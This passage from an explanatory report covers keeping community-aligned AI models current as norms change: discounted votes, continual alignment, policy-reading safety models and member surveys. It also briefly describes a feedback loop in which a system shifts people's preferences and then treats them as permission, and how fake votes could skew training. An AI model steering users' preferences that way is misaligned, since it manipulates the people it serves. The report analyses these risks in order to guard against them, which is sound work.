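| 0.95 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2 |

A single factor works poorly for subjects that come up once a year. At 0.83, judgments from last year's holiday threads have 11% of the weight of new ones, even if members' views on those threads never changed. A small forum might have too few recent judgments to replace them.

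### Adding new preferences to an existing model

*COPR* (2023) points out that retraining on a whole archive for every update is expensive. Continual alignment instead trains the existing model further on new preferences. Its main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier while learning something new.

*Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes several ways to limit forgetting. CPPO reweights training examples to balance learning new behavior against keeping old behavior. It builds on proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model to score well with a reward model. COPR, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, calculates targets for how the model should have responded at earlier stages and penalizes the model for moving away from them.

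Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, combined three safeguards. They mixed stored examples from earlier training into each new dataset, and they changed the DPO loss to

$$L = -\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)^2 \log \sigma(m)$$

The squared factor reduces the weight on pairs that the model already gets right. It is 0.25 when the model is undecided, 0.01 when σ(*m*) is 0.9, and 0.81 when σ(*m*) is 0.1.

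The last safeguard filters the update to the model's parameters after each round of training. It discards the weakest components as noise, then halves the part of the update that lies along the directions of earlier updates, because that part could overwrite earlier learning. It leaves the rest unchanged.

Li and colleagues trained a model on six datasets in sequence, covering subjects such as following instructions, helpfulness, safety and factual accuracy. A language model graded its answers. The table shows the average grade on all six tasks at the end of training, and how much grades on earlier tasks had changed since the model learned them.

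| Method | Final grade | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Stored examples only | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| CPPO | 46.1 | −10.2 |
| All six datasets at once | 57.0 | – |

LifeAlign did about as well as a model that had all the data from the start. Filtering the updates produced most of the gain, raising the final grade to 55.6 without the new loss. But the advantage depended on the underlying model. With Mistral, stored examples alone reached 59.4, compared with 60.1 for LifeAlign.

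None of this shows that the methods can follow a changing norm, because the benchmarks are sequences of different tasks. According to Li and colleagues, CPPO's test split one collection of Reddit summaries in two, and COPR's used three datasets. A sequence of separate datasets about safety and helpfulness doesn't record a change in a community's norms, even though the two goals can conflict. Chen and colleagues distinguish forgetting an old preference from a conflict between an old preference and a new one. They found that most methods address only forgetting and that no dedicated benchmark tests conflicts between norms.

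When a norm reverses, the model should forget the old one, and LifeAlign's safeguards against forgetting would hinder that. Suppose a model has learned to prefer plain replies with a probability of 0.9, but its stored examples still include pairs in which the sarcastic reply won. The squared factor is 0.81 for those pairs and 0.01 for new pairs in which the plain reply won, so training pushes the model hardest toward the norm that members have dropped.

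The filter could have a similar effect. If a model's preference for sarcasm were a single number, earlier training might have raised it from 0 to 1, and new votes would lower it to −1 without the filter. The filter would halve this update of −2, leaving the model at 0, with no preference either way.

Continual alignment is better suited to changes that leave most norms intact. If members start rejecting sarcasm but still expect evidence and civility, stored pairs can help the model keep meeting those expectations. Someone would first have to remove the pairs that reward sarcasm, which requires knowing which norm changed.

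### Letting the model read the current rules

Both of these remedies change the model. An alternative is to give the model the text of the community's current rules each time it judges a comment, so that updating it only requires editing that text.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that work this way. They take a policy and a piece of content, and return a decision with the reasoning behind it. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use them to identify posts about cheating. It reports that a similar internal tool lets it change policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, but that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In some product launches, this kind of checking used as much as 16% of total computing power.

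Newer models have made speed less of a problem. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes a small model that reads a policy and is fast enough for live chat. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) presents an open model that can answer many policy questions at once. The model in *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) first finds the relevant part of a large, editable set of policies. It took 58 milliseconds on average and was correct on 93.7% of 7,033 cases.

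Accuracy is much lower when a model has to apply a long policy in detail. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 invented conversations between people and chatbots. The simplest policies had about 16 separate rules. Harder ones added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest also used made-up concepts that no model could have seen in training. The table shows how often a model listed exactly the rules a conversation broke.

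| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With made-up concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate accuracy on individual rules, because a single mistake makes the whole list wrong. The study's other figures imply that GPT-5.5 got about 4% of individual rules wrong in the simplest policies and between 6% and 9% in the hardest. Newer models may do better, but rules in real communities often have exceptions, such as allowing jokes except under serious posts. Checking one rule at a time helped the smaller model greatly with exceptions, though it takes more computing.

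A model could apply the written rules perfectly and still make different decisions from the moderators. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to predict removals in 97 subreddits. Its average F1 score was 0.70 when given only a subreddit's name and 0.68 when also given the official rules. Models trained on each subreddit's past removals averaged 0.81. Kim and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT could already detect common violations such as hate speech and spam, and that the wording of more specific rules doesn't show how moderators apply them.

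Rules did help in some subreddits with unusual expectations. They raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48 on r/fantasyfootball and from 0.57 to 0.70 on r/Games. Training on past removals still did better, with scores of 0.82 and 0.85. The comparison may understate how well rules work, because the rules were probably several years newer than the removals.

Later models had trouble too. Even on undisputed human decisions, the best model that Alipour and colleagues tested did only modestly better than guessing, although it had each subreddit's description and rules. In disputed cases, its decisions matched those of experienced moderators more often, and matched removals more often than approvals. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes an earlier test in which GPT-3.5's accuracy varied widely across 95 communities, depending on their rules and the context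 of the comments.

Most of these tools judge existing text. A community could use one to check a chatbot's drafts and block those that break a rule, but the chatbot wouldn't learn which permitted replies members like best. Written rules contain little of that information, and many subreddits have no written rules.

### Asking members again

Surveying members can reveal unwritten norms that a rules page leaves out. It also measures current opinion directly, so developers don't have to guess how quickly old votes become outdated.

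A survey needs few people to detect a large change. Suppose 60% of members accepted a sarcastic reply in one survey and 30% accept it now. By the formula used earlier for removal rates, about 40 people per survey give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take nearly 400 people per survey. These figures assume a random sample of members, whereas an open poll attracts the people who care most about the result. Asking some members about the same reply twice within a few weeks would show how much of the difference between surveys is noise.

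The answers could become new preference pairs or help moderators write a clearer rule. They could also provide an estimate of when a norm changed, a date that Son and colleagues took as given in their last experiment.

A system can also use feedback without retraining its language model. In *PREFER*, Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026) built a system that summarizes product reviews for individual shoppers. It keeps a weight for each topic a shopper might care about, such as durability or value for money. If a shopper rates a summary higher than usual, the system raises the weights of the topics the summary emphasized. It then uses the new weights to choose which reviews to summarize next.

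A forum could keep similar weights for humor, bluntness or the use of evidence, and adjust them as members rate the model's replies. But Roy and colleagues used mainly simulated feedback to test how their system adapts. In a separate study, people preferred tailored summaries to generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons, but that study didn't test whether the system could keep up with changing tastes. A community would also have to combine ratings from people who disagree.

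Frequent surveys can also tire members out, and some requests can harm them, such as asking people in eating disorder groups to rate distressing posts.

### Manipulation, noise and speed

These studies don't compare the four remedies with one another, but the way each one works suggests the following differences.

| Remedy | Time to take effect | Data needed | Exposure to manipulated votes | Response to noise and harmful shifts |
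|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting old judgments | Months | A steady supply of dated judgments | High | Follows both, faster with a lower factor |
| Continual alignment | Months, with less computing | New pairs and stored old ones | Medium | Slow to follow either |
| Reading current rules | Minutes | A clear, up-to-date policy | Low | Ignores noise in votes but applies a harmful rule at once |
| Asking members again | Weeks, plus any retraining | Dozens to hundreds of answers per question | Low for invited samples, high for open polls | Can measure noise but follows a harmful majority |

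Discounting older votes makes manipulation easier because recent votes count most. Suppose an organized group adds as many fake votes in one month as the forum normally gets. In a ten-year archive without discounting, the fake votes make up 0.8% of the total weight. With a monthly discount factor of 0.83, they make up about 14%. Their share falls to about 2% after a year, but a model trained just after the campaign would have learned from them.

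An invited survey is harder to manipulate. If 5% of eligible accounts belong to the group, it will give about 5% of the answers, however active those accounts are. Rules are safe from fake votes, but they give a lot of power to anyone who can edit them. When the fan wiki's founder changed the rules single-handedly, a model given those rules would have changed too.

Combining remedies would make these failures less likely. A forum could apply new rules immediately, discount old votes gradually and use a small survey to check whether a sudden change in votes reflects what members think. This would do little to stop a harmful change that most members support. On Voat, a survey might have confirmed that the remaining members accepted the more toxic tone.

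### Which norms should stay fixed

Some norms might be better left out of automatic updates. Chen and colleagues ask whether basic safety constraints should override a community's latest preferences. They suggest storing safety constraints in frozen parts of the model and changeable preferences in small add-on modules.

The argument for a fixed limit is clearest where following the majority could seriously hurt someone. If a support group came to tolerate dangerous dieting advice, that advice could harm a vulnerable newcomer even if every other member approved of it. The people at risk may also be outnumbered or may already have left, so recent votes would hardly reflect their views. A fixed limit would also interrupt the feedback loop that Carroll and colleagues describe, in which a system changes what people want and then treats their new preferences as permission to continue.

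One objection to keeping standards fixed is that whoever chooses them may choose badly. This is the problem of reward lock-in described by Carroll and colleagues, in which a system committed to earlier standards can hold people to them after they have good reasons to change. Views about which words are insulting or which subjects people may discuss openly have often changed for the better. A company that fixed its own standards across thousands of communities could prevent such changes and erase legitimate differences between groups. For example, a ban on discussing eating disorders might protect people on a general forum but make a support group useless.

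Even a norm that everyone wants to keep needs interpretation. In one example from Alipour and colleagues, a filter enforcing a ban on transgender topics removed a comment about people being "entrenched in education" because "entrenched" contains "tren". A model that reads policies should avoid such crude errors, but it would still need new examples as language and circumstances changed.

A reasonable compromise is to protect a few norms against serious harm and let people change them only through an open, deliberate process. Votes and replies would still update the model's tone and tastes, but they couldn't remove a ban on encouraging self-harm. This doesn't settle who should run the process, since platforms, moderators and members may all have a claim.

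Chen and colleagues present frozen safety layers as promising but untested, and new modules could change how a model uses its frozen parts. A separate checker with its own policy would be easier to inspect, but it would have to apply platform-wide limits that override local rules, along with any exceptions for groups such as eating disorder communities. Zhang and colleagues found that models make many more mistakes when rules interact in this way.
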